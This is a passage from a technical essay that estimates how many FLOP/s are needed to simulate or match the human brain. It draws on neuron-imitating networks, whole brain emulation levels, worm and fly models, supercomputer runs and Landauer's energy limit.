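First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 channels = 5.7×10^6 multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4×10^6 multiply-adds

Total: about 10^7 multiply-adds per millisecond

10^7 × 1,000 milliseconds × 2 FLOP = 2×10^10 FLOP/s per cell

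2×10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2×10^21 FLOP/s

### Scaling the network up to a brain

The last line treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Shapira and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about 16 billion. Most of the brain's other neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which have little room for dendritic computation. Using the network only for cortical neurons reduces the total to 3×10^20 FLOP/s. Even modeling each of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons with the full Hodgkin-Huxley equations would add only 8×10^16 FLOP/s.

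The estimate might also be too low, because real cortical neurons have many more than 1,278 inputs. With the 17,500 synapses that Lennie's figures imply, the larger first layer would make the whole network take nine times as much arithmetic. But nearly all of the extra operations would multiply weights by zero, since most inputs carry no spike in a given millisecond. A program that skipped the zeros would spend most of its time on the other six layers, which take about 7×10^9 FLOP/s however many synapses the cell has. For 16 billion neurons, that is about 10^20 FLOP/s.

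Beniaguev and colleagues also reported that the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed cell model it imitated. An online forum post about an early version of the study, also titled *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, gives a factor of about 2,000. If running time were proportional to the amount of arithmetic, a brain made of detailed models would need about 4×10^24 FLOP/s, close to the loose figure of 10^24.

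Running time also depends on the hardware, though, and neural networks suit graphics processors unusually well. Counting the operations gives a much lower figure. If each of the 639 segments takes as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the cell needs 8×10^8 FLOP/s and 10^11 cells need 8×10^19. The extra channels, the synapses and finer time steps might raise that total a hundredfold, but it would still be less than 1% of 10^24. By this count, the network could use at least as much arithmetic as the simulation it replaced. Its size would then partly reflect how poorly its design suits modelling a neuron, as well as the neuron's complexity.

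### Smaller networks for the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound. They had tried only two types of network, and training might have missed a smaller one that worked. They released their data so that others could look for one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) models a neuron with a network designed to resemble one. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it has to process recent input again every millisecond. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, or ELM, has about 20 memory units whose contents fade at different speeds. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the new input with these memories and updates them. A version called Branch-ELM first adds together the inputs from neighbouring synapses, in 45 groups that represent dendritic branches.

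Both versions matched the accuracy of the seven-layer network with far fewer parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. So did an LSTM, an older type of network with memory. Each of these networks uses each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, so the computation they need is easy to estimate. The figures below for the three smaller networks also include the small amount of computation needed to model the fading of each input signal.

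| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells | FLOP/s for 16 billion cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10^7 | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 | 3×10^20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5×10^8 | 5×10^19 | 9×10^18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 | 2×10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2×10^7 | 2×10^18 | 3×10^17 |

The estimate for the same simulated cell fell by a factor of about 1,000 in three years, without any new discovery about neurons. It could fall further, because the input signals on Branch-ELM's branches all fade at the same rate, so their sums need new arithmetic only when a spike arrives. The rest of the network takes about 7×10^6 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 16 billion cells, which is the top of the range Carlsmith got by counting synaptic events.

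Branch-ELM's success also supports part of the tree-structure argument. If simple addition within each branch loses almost no accuracy, the important nonlinear steps are few and come after the sums. However, the network's accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues ignored which synapses were neighbours. The network also lets all 45 branches interact freely, which a real dendritic tree would not.

A point neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, was not enough for this task, scoring an AUC of only 0.912 on the same data. ELM networks did clearly worse without a hidden layer or with too few memory units. Predicting this cell's spikes to the millisecond seems to take roughly a thousand times more arithmetic than Izhikevich's model.

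All of these networks learned to imitate a simulated cell, and Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith he doubted that such detailed models necessarily capture everything a neuron does. If they omit something important, reproducing a real neuron's work could take more computation than the networks use. It could take much less if the brain tolerates errors in individual spikes, as the unreliability of its synapses suggests. Because the training input was random, the networks may also have had to be accurate in situations that never occur in a real neuron.

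### Human neurons

The simulated cell came from a rat, and human neurons are larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a review, reports that the dendrites of a pyramidal cell near the surface of the cortex have a total length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared models of 12 human and 12 rat cells from several layers of the cortex. They trained the same three-layer network, with 128 units per layer, to predict each cell and measured how well it did. They converted its AUC into a complexity index:

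index = log10(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22. The network's AUC was about 0.006 below perfect for a typical human cell and 0.003 below for a typical rat cell.

The total area of a cell's dendrites explained 74 percent of the variation in the index. Synapses also contributed to the difference between the species, which shrank when the researchers gave every cell rat synapses. Human NMDA receptors in these models respond more steeply to voltage than rat receptors do, though Aizenbud and colleagues cite one study that contradicts this.

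The work appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026. In a press release, BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), Idan Segev called the human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The index doesn't measure how many FLOP/s a neuron is equivalent to. It ranks cells by how hard they are for one particular network to imitate. Its values depend on that network, although the ranking stayed nearly the same with two or seven layers. The neuron models also had no active channels in their dendrites, so they omit the dendritic spikes those channels produce.

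The trained networks allow a rough estimate of the computation needed. The researchers' Hugging Face page, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists each network at 59 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 15 million parameters, or 3×10^10 FLOP/s if the network uses each one every millisecond. The networks reached AUCs of about 0.993 to 0.996 on the human cells. A network that predicts a human cell quite well therefore needs about as much computation as the seven-layer network for a rat cell, so the extra complexity of human neurons gives little reason to raise the estimate by an order of magnitude. If a design like Branch-ELM also works on human cells, the computation needed could be far lower.

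### Predicting a neuron and matching its abilities

Even if predicting a neuron's behavior took 2×10^10 FLOP/s, the neuron might not do that much useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do the other things a supercomputer can.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing more directly whether a layer 5 neuron is equivalent to a deep network, by trying to teach the neuron something such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could learn to do this.

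Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, trained a detailed model of a pyramidal cell to perform computations usually associated with networks, by adjusting only the strengths of its synapses. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) trained a model of the rat layer 5 cell, using a neural network that imitates the cell to work out how to adjust the strength and position of each synapse. The trained cell classified images and sounds much better than a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron did. It also solved 10-bit parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ten bits contains an odd number of ones. Removing the NMDA receptors or collapsing the dendrites markedly reduced its performance.

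These results are good evidence that dendrites can do useful computations that point neurons can't, at least in a simulation. They don't show that living neurons learn such tasks, because the training method relied on a calculation that a real cell may be unable to perform. The tasks also require far less than 10^10 FLOP/s. A computer can solve 10-bit parity with nine exclusive-or operations, each of which compares two bits, so a cell that gave 100 answers a second would match only 900 of these very simple operations a second.

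## Simulating the brain, from groups of neurons down to molecules

Anyone who wants to simulate a whole brain has to choose a level of abstraction, and single neurons are only one of the options. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out eleven levels, adapted from a list that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. The coarsest represents the brain as a set of functions, in the style of early AI programs, and the finest follows quantum interactions in and between molecules. For eight levels in between, they estimated the computing power by multiplying three numbers:

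entities × FLOP per entity per time step × time steps per second = FLOP/s

| What the program tracks | Entities | FLOP per entity per step | Steps per second | Published FLOP/s | Actual product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Voltages and ion channels along each neuron | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 to 10^23 |
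| Concentrations of small molecules (the metabolome) | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins (the proteome) | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Locations of those complexes in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

In the first row, the simulation divides the brain into 10^8 groups of about 1,000 neurons. From the third row on, it divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks more variables per compartment in later rows. At the metabolome level, it tracks 100 chemical concentrations in each compartment. In the last row, it no longer uses compartments and instead tracks the position and velocity of every molecule in steps of 10^-15 seconds.

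The published total for the spiking network doesn't match the numbers beside it, which give 10^19 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith noticed. The row for voltages and ion channels is ambiguous because it lists 1,000 FLOP "per ms per compartment" but also 10,000 steps per second. The total is 10^21 FLOP/s if the 1,000 FLOP cover a whole millisecond, and 10^22, the published figure, if they cover one step. If each of the ten variables needs its own 1,000 FLOP per step, the total is 10^23.

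An appendix to the same study gives only 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s for nearly the same model, with 10^11 neurons of 10,000 compartments each, all simulated with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 1,200 FLOP per second for each compartment, but Izhikevich, whose figure they used, had counted 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. Correcting this gives 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s, which agrees with the lowest reading of the table.

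Sandberg and Bostrom called their counts "quite debatable" but did not need them to be exact. They wanted to know when computers would be fast enough to simulate a brain, and they estimated that a tenfold error would move the date by only about five years.

The choice of time step affects the totals as much as the amount of biological detail does. The estimate rises by 28 orders of magnitude from groups of neurons to single molecules. Twelve of these come from the larger number of entities, three from more arithmetic per entity, and thirteen from shorter time steps. Most of the molecules are water, and a kilogram of water contains about 3×10^25 of them. A computer running at 10^43 FLOP/s would therefore spend most of its time simulating interactions between water molecules.

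A model can ignore such detail if the system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour hardly depends on exactly what its small parts do. For example, a program can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic, without calculating the currents in its circuits. Physicists can likewise predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, because their small movements keep affecting the large ones.

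Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such break somewhere above the atomic scale. One candidate is the synapse, where a simple rule for how synaptic strengths change might replace the chemistry. Another is the step from single molecules to concentrations. They conclude that brain emulation is infeasible if no break exists at any level. The figure of 10^43 therefore applies only if there is no break above the level of single molecules.

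### What the workshop participants expected

In the informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants chose a level between spiking neurons and the metabolome, corresponding to 10^19 to 10^25 FLOP/s after the multiplication is corrected. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements as detailed as the states and locations of protein complexes, though a mature emulation could mostly use spiking neurons and their electrical properties.

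Fiala thought a model of spiking neurons was the least detailed kind that could capture what distinguishes one person's brain from another's. He thought fully modeling ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and the randomness of synapses would probably require detail at the level of the metabolome or finer.

Carlsmith warns that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants, including Merkle and Freitas, who had both published their own estimates, and several people from outside neuroscience, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. Someone who believed that a brain emulation must track every molecule would have had little reason to spend two days planning one, so the participants probably leaned towards lower requirements. But the question pushed their answers up, because they were asked about emulating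 a brain, in some cases a particular person's, which is a stricter requirement than matching its performance on tasks.

### Estimates that count molecules

Three other authors reached very high figures by starting from the molecules inside neurons. Thagard began with the number of proteins in a cell, about a billion. He multiplied it by the number of neurons, and then by a million, his guess at how many neurons a single hormone-releasing neuron can influence:

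10^9 proteins × 10^11 neurons × 10^6 = 10^26

He published 10^23 because he had multiplied the first two numbers incorrectly. He also admitted that he did not know how to estimate the third.

A bigger problem is that none of the three numbers is a rate. Multiplying proteins by the cells they might influence gives a number of possible connections. Calling the result "calculations per second" assumes that each connection performs one calculation every second, and Thagard gave no reason for that rate. His estimate does support a weaker claim, that counting only neurons and synapses leaves out a vast number of parts that could process information. He did not think every model of the mind has to include them, and compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different journeys.

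Jack Tuszynski counted the building blocks of microtubules, protein filaments that help give cells their shape. Each block is a pair of proteins that can take several forms. Sandberg and Bostrom report that he treated these forms as stored bits, with 8×10^19 of them in the brain, and assumed that they could switch every nanosecond:

8×10^19 bits × 10^9 switches per second = 8×10^28 switches per second

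They list this as 10^28 FLOP/s, counting each switch as a FLOP. That is nearly 10^18 switches a second inside each neuron, yet the average neuron fires at most about once a second. For the estimate to describe useful computation, those switches would have to affect when the neuron fires or how its synapses change. The total also far exceeds the limit of 2×10^22 irreversible operations that Sandberg derived from the brain's energy use.

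Markram's figure of 4×10^29 FLOP/s is for a molecular simulation of the human brain in real time. Carlsmith cites it without a derivation. Divided among 10^25 molecules, it allows 40,000 FLOP/s for each. At Sandberg and Bostrom's 1,000 FLOP per update, a program could update each molecule only 40 times a second, far too rarely to follow its movements. Markram must therefore have had in mind a simulation that groups molecules together or leaves most of them out, as the levels that track protein complexes do. Those levels take 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s, a range that includes Markram's figure.

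In 2012, Markram had estimated that a very detailed brain simulation would require 10^18 FLOP/s. His two estimates differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude, though both are for detailed simulations of the brain.

### The worm and the fly

Researchers can establish which level is detailed enough only with a model that behaves like the animal it simulates, not by multiplication. They have come closest with very small animals.

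The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so computing power is no obstacle to simulating its nervous system. Simulating each neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take about 4×10^8 FLOP/s in total. Using the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed for one rat neuron to simulate each worm neuron would take 6×10^12 FLOP/s in total, a small fraction of what one V100 can do. Yet Stephen Larson told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the nervous system's biological behaviour.

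Models have improved since then. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an online summary of their longer survey, simulations now combine the worm's nervous system with its body and surroundings and reproduce some basic behaviours. Researchers also have about ten wiring maps from different worms, but these maps don't include the strengths of the connections, and researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The models may therefore fall short of the worm more because measurements are missing than because the equations lack detail. Until researchers make those measurements, the worm provides little evidence about how detailed a model has to be.

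Evidence from the fruit fly is better and favours simple models. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and researchers have mapped and checked the complete wiring of its brain. Philip Shiu, one of the survey's authors, and his colleagues used such a map to build a model of the whole brain from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. These model neurons have no dendrites or internal chemistry, and simulating neurons of similar complexity takes only about 10^4 FLOP/s each. Models of this kind have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself.

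To simulate these behaviours, knowing which neurons connect to which seems to matter more than knowing how each cell works internally. But feeding and grooming are largely built-in routines, and a model with fixed connections cannot learn a new habit. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most current models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. The fly results are strong evidence that simple model neurons can reproduce some of what a brain does, but they don't show that such neurons can reproduce everything a human brain can learn.

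### Simulations on supercomputers

Large simulations of mammalian brains show how much computing power each level of detail takes in practice, including the overheads that Sandberg and Bostrom's multiplication leaves out.

In 2006, researchers used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to simulate part of the cortex, with 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses. The processors had a nominal capacity of 1.15×10^13 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so running the model in real time would have required about 7×10^16 FLOP/s. Most of the computation was for the synapses, so the estimate can be scaled by synapse count. Scaling to the 10^15 synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assume for a human brain gives 6×10^21 FLOP/s. That is within the range in their table for simulating voltages and ion channels, even though they allowed 10,000 compartments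 per neuron and this model had only six. These estimates assume the processors ran at their nominal capacity, but the program may have performed far fewer FLOP.

A year later, another team simulated 8 million of Izhikevich's simpler neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, on a Blue Gene machine with 4,096 processors. Their simulation ran ten times slower than real time, although it had more than four times as many synapses as the 2006 model and let them learn. Per synapse, it was thousands of times faster. The team gained some of this speed by combining all the spikes travelling between two processors into a single message, and the neurons in their model also fired at a low rate.

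Izhikevich had already simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses in 2005, on just 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days:

27 processors × 3×10^9 cycles per second × 4.3×10^6 = 3.5×10^17 cycles

His own estimate for a real-time simulation was a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, which is almost the same number. Processor cycles are not equivalent to FLOP, and some of them went into regenerating the network's anatomy. Still, his result is much closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons than to any figure lower in their table.

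Researchers now run their largest simulations on clusters of graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some have approached the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons, and describe these runs as tests of feasibility. They estimate that a simulation on that scale needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory, while a mouse brain would take 5×10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The human figure is equivalent to about 25 Fugaku supercomputers, and it equals Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons once the multiplication is corrected. Either figure could fall considerably if a program updated synapses only when spikes occurred.

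A simulated brain would also need a body and something to perceive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a realistic body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and convincing surroundings for all the senses several times that. Together these are trivial next to 10^19 FLOP/s, but about half the computing power needed to simulate a brain by groups of neurons.

None of these large simulations has shown that a particular level of detail is necessary or sufficient for simulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Builders of human-scale models therefore must fill in nearly all of the wiring by rule or at random. The results show how fast a computer can process a network of that size, but no one would expect the network to reproduce human abilities such as conversation.

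### Does the brain's chemistry need its own arithmetic?

Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs. Candidates they list include glia, hormones, neuromodulators, direct electrical connections between neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They propose answering the question by collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which details a model can omit.

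Learning is one of the better arguments for including molecules. A synapse changes its strength through a long chain of chemical reactions. A signalling molecule binds to a receptor on the outside of the cell, and this releases messengers inside the cell. The messengers switch on enzymes, each of which can activate hundreds of other molecules, until the cell alters its membrane or builds new proteins. Thagard cites a proof that chemical reactions can carry out any computation a digital computer can, and work by the biologist Dennis Bray on how networks of proteins could be trained much like artificial neural networks. Neurons may have evolved to use these abilities, and if so, one number per synapse would be a poor summary of what the cell has learned.

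Neuromodulators are an even clearer case of chemistry affecting behaviour. They can change how a neuron responds to the same input and reconfigure a whole circuit without altering its wiring. Thagard gives the example of coffee, which sharpens thinking because caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that dampens neurons' activity.

Glia seem to take part as well. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes track how often the animal's actions have failed and, after enough failures, trigger a change in its behaviour. Astrocytes can also detect the activity of a single synapse, and some respond to nearby neurons within about 120 milliseconds.

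Carlsmith accepts that many of these processes matter, but argues that they may add little to the computing power a model needs. Most are slow. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptide, a common type of neuromodulator, and a cell that releases the hormone oxytocin sends out about one packet every few seconds. Many of these signals also reach every nearby cell that has the right receptor, so a program could represent such a signal with a single concentration for the whole region and update it a few times a second.

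Sandberg and Bostrom don't take advantage of this slowness in their figures for the chemical levels. Their model of the proteome updates 10^19 concentrations 10,000 times a second, but biologists call it rapid when a cell starts to read out a gene within minutes. If the program updated each concentration once a second, the total would fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP/s, with no loss of chemical detail. Some proteins change within milliseconds and would need more frequent updates. Eve Marder, who studies the stomach rhythms of crabs, cautions that fast and slow processes in the nervous system constantly affect each other, and that researchers separate them partly for their own convenience. Her caution is a reason to let the slow variables influence the fast ones, but a program can do that without updating both equally often.

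The chemistry could even reduce the number of values a model has to track. Nitric oxide, a gas that neurons release, spreads easily through cell membranes. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested that the brain may therefore adjust neighbouring synapses as a group instead of one at a time. A model of learning could then store fewer separate changes than there are synapses.

In 2002, Thagard thought glia outnumbered neurons by 10 to 50 times, but better counts have since put the ratio at about one to one. If an average glial cell took as much arithmetic to model as an average neuron, including glia would only double the total. One study also estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's information processing.

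The number of synapses that glia touch might still be a reason for concern. Another study estimated that one human astrocyte serves about two million synapses, though that can't be the average for the whole brain. If astrocytes make up 20 to 40 percent of glia, there are at least 1.7×10^10 of them. At two million synapses each, they would serve at least 3×10^16 synapses, more than thirty times the highest synapse count Carlsmith uses.

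The electric field around active neurons is easier to dismiss. It can shift a neighbouring neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts from its firing threshold. In a living brain, the constant arrival of other signals may mask this effect.

Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, are the hardest of these mechanisms to rule out as a major addition to the computing power needed. They are fast and precise, and they pass current all the time, so a simple program would update them at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, each gap junction would need 1,000 updates a second, as many as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second. An average of just one to ten gap junctions per neuron would therefore double the number of updates, but a hundredfold increase would take hundreds per neuron.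 Barak Pearlmutter expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they respond almost linearly and without delay. Carlsmith guesses that they add little, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as a minor part of how the brain processes information, but he is less sure about them than about most of the other mechanisms.

### A warning from computer chips

Adding detail to a model can also inflate an estimate without making it more accurate. Carlsmith's comparison with the V100 puts a number on the problem. Suppose an engineer had no idea how the chip worked and tried to estimate its power by counting its smallest active parts. It has about 2×10^10 transistors and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives:

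2×10^10 transistors × 10^9 ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2×10^19 FLOP/s

The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the engineer's estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

Programmers who have simulated old chips in this way have run into the same problem. The MOS 6502 processor originally ran at about a million cycles per second. One program that simulated each of its transistors ran at only a thousand, on a computer with a clock speed of about a billion, so each cycle of the old chip took a million cycles of the new one. The true overhead is even larger, because a modern processor does much more in each cycle.

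Dividing brain estimates by 200,000 on this basis would be a mistake, because a transistor in a digital chip does very little and a synapse may do considerably more. An analog circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, while a digital chip needs a group of transistors to add two numbers. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or an adding circuit. Estimates could also be too low, because a model at the wrong level might not do what the brain does at all.

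### Groups of neurons as the basic unit

If neurons are more like transistors, the right level of simulation may be coarser than a single cell. Meister argues that the brain is wasteful because it uses many noisy neurons to represent a quantity a computer could store once, which also suggests a coarser level.

Recordings from living animals support this idea. Neurons in a network tend to vary their activity together, so the network produces far fewer patterns than it could if each cell varied independently. Neuroscientists call this limited set of patterns a neural manifold. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, who report that about ten variables are enough to describe the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons.

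If ten variables could replace each group of a thousand neurons, the brain's 10^11 neurons would shrink to 10^9 variables. The reduction in connections could be even greater. Two groups of a thousand neurons can have up to a million connections between them, but a hundred numbers are enough to describe how each of ten variables affects each of ten others.

Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same idea more cautiously in their figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for groups of neurons, since they still allow 100,000 connections for each group. In 2007, the Swedish researchers Christopher Johansson and Anders Lansner built a similar model of the cortex, using minicolumns, which are small vertical clusters of neurons, as its basic units. They calculated that a Blue Gene supercomputer of the time could run a network the size of a macaque's cortex in real time if the program kept scaling up smoothly.

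Zanichelli and colleagues would not count a model that summarises groups of neurons as an emulation, because they require at least one unit for every neuron. Such a model might still be enough to match the brain's task performance. Carlsmith thinks this approach could bring the computing requirement well below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and says he would have investigated it next.

It is hard to tell from these recordings how far below the number of neurons the number of variables in a simulation could be, because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, such as choosing between two options, which may require only a few patterns of activity. The same thousand neurons might produce a different ten-variable pattern for each of the many things the animal knows how to do. A program that had to cover all of them would need many more than ten variables, perhaps nearly as many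 as there are neurons.

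## Limits set by energy and communication

Every estimate so far depends on choosing which parts of the brain to count. The brain's energy supply provides a check that doesn't depend on that choice. If each step of a computation uses at least some minimum amount of energy, a brain running on 20 watts can perform only a limited number of steps per second, whatever the steps are. Carlsmith calls this the limit method.

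Some physical limits are too high to narrow estimates for the brain. Carlsmith cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second, which is more than seven orders of magnitude above the highest estimate for the brain. Such a computer's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The energy needed to erase information sets a much lower limit.

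### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

Landauer's principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, but only one after a computer resets it to 0. The reset lowers the cell's entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much, which it does by giving off heat. Most physicists accept the principle, and several experiments have supported it.

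For a brain at 310 K, the calculation is short:

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3×10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3×10^-21 joules = 7×10^21 bits per second

Using the full 20 watts overstates the limit, since perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep such as making proteins, but excluding that share would lower the result by less than half. Cold weather doesn't raise the limit, because the brain must release its heat into the blood and skull, which stay warm. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case. He thought a rigorous calculation for the brain would take a large research project.

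Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6×10^22 irreversible operations per second. He also started from 20 watts, but divided it by 1.3×10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.30) in the formula instead of the natural logarithm, which would give 1.3×10^-21. The error makes his limit about 2.4 times too high, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

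### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses at least one number's worth of bits. Real circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current design for a digital multiplier erases 8*n*² bits to multiply two *n*-bit numbers, or 512 bits when *n* is 8. The maximum for a 20-watt computer at body temperature therefore depends on what each operation uses:

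| Minimum used by each operation | Maximum operations per second |
|---|---|
| One bit erased | 7×10^21 |
| 4 bits erased (a 4-bit FLOP with no intermediate losses) | 2×10^21 |
| 8 bits erased (an 8-bit FLOP with no intermediate losses) | 9×10^20 |
| One molecule of ATP | 2×10^20 |
| Ten molecules of ATP | 2×10^19 |
| 512 bits erased (an 8-bit digital multiplication) | 10^19 |

These limits apply to a computer that does ordinary arithmetic, and the brain may work differently. In principle, a computation can avoid erasing bits. An adder that turns 5 and 3 into 8 loses its inputs, because 6 and 2 give the same answer. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5, and Landauer's principle no longer sets a minimum energy for the addition. Computer scientists can convert any computation into reversible steps like this, apparently with only a moderate increase in time and memory. The philosopher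 of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of finding the two prime factors of a number. Each product has only one pair of prime factors, so the task requires no erasure, yet it can take a great many FLOP.

To benefit from reversible steps, a computer also needs parts that waste almost no energy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, expects this to take engineering far more precise than that of today's best devices. The physicist Jared Kaplan thinks it unlikely that anything as large and warm as the brain computes reversibly, because neurons have to boost their signals above the noise and rely on diffusion, which increases entropy. Frank is less sure, and thinks some processes in the brain could be nearly reversible.

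Another difficulty is that an energy limit on what a system can compute doesn't limit the FLOP needed to simulate it, which can far exceed the number of bits the system erases. A kilogram of still water, for example, uses no power, so it can't erase any bits. Following each of its 3×10^25 molecules would still take 3×10^43 FLOP/s, using Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance of 1,000 FLOP per molecule every 10^-15 seconds.

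Carlsmith needs two further claims to get from the energy limit to the FLOP/s that the brain's tasks require. The first is that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, or uses as much energy as erasing one. The second is that a single FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that step. Kaplan and another physicist, Jess Riedel, expect both to be true. Riedel gives the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly all the information.

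Carlsmith finds the argument from energy use stronger than the argument from erasure. Splitting one molecule of ATP releases about 25*kT*, or 36 times Landauer's minimum, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten such molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. That would put the maximum at 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The argument rests on the brain's energy budget and a judgement about how much its chemistry can achieve, so, as Carlsmith points out, it hardly depends on Landauer's principle. The judgement could be wrong if the brain has some very efficient, unnoticed mechanism. Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's task performance takes more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

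### Estimates above the limit

All the estimates from scaling up the retina or counting synaptic events are below 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Giving every neuron a seven-layer network yields 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is also below that figure, but a 20-watt computer could reach that speed only if each FLOP erased no more than about three bits. The estimate from Sandberg and Bostrom's model of voltages and ion channels could be above or below 7×10^21 FLOP/s, since their table can be read as 10^21 to 10^23.

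The estimates based on the brain's chemistry are all too high. They include Thagard's protein count, Tuszynski's microtubules, Markram's molecular simulation, and every level in Sandberg and Bostrom's table from the metabolome up, at 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP/s. No computer doing ordinary arithmetic could run these models on the brain's 20 watts. The estimates measure the computation needed to simulate the matter in a brain rather than the computation the brain can perform. One could make the same kind of estimate for a kilogram of water. An emulation at that level of detail would still need computing power on that scale, but the computer could use more than 20 watts.

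Sandberg's use of the limit shows how easy it is to confuse the two quantities. He divided his 1.6×10^22 operations per second among 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which allows each synapse 20 million operations per second. Simulating a synapse with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, only about 17 times less, so he concluded that synapses are fairly efficient computers. That follows only if everything the equations describe is useful work. As he noted, Izhikevich's simpler model takes about a hundredth of the arithmetic, and by that standard a synapse would look about a hundred times less efficient.

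### How far the brain is from the limit

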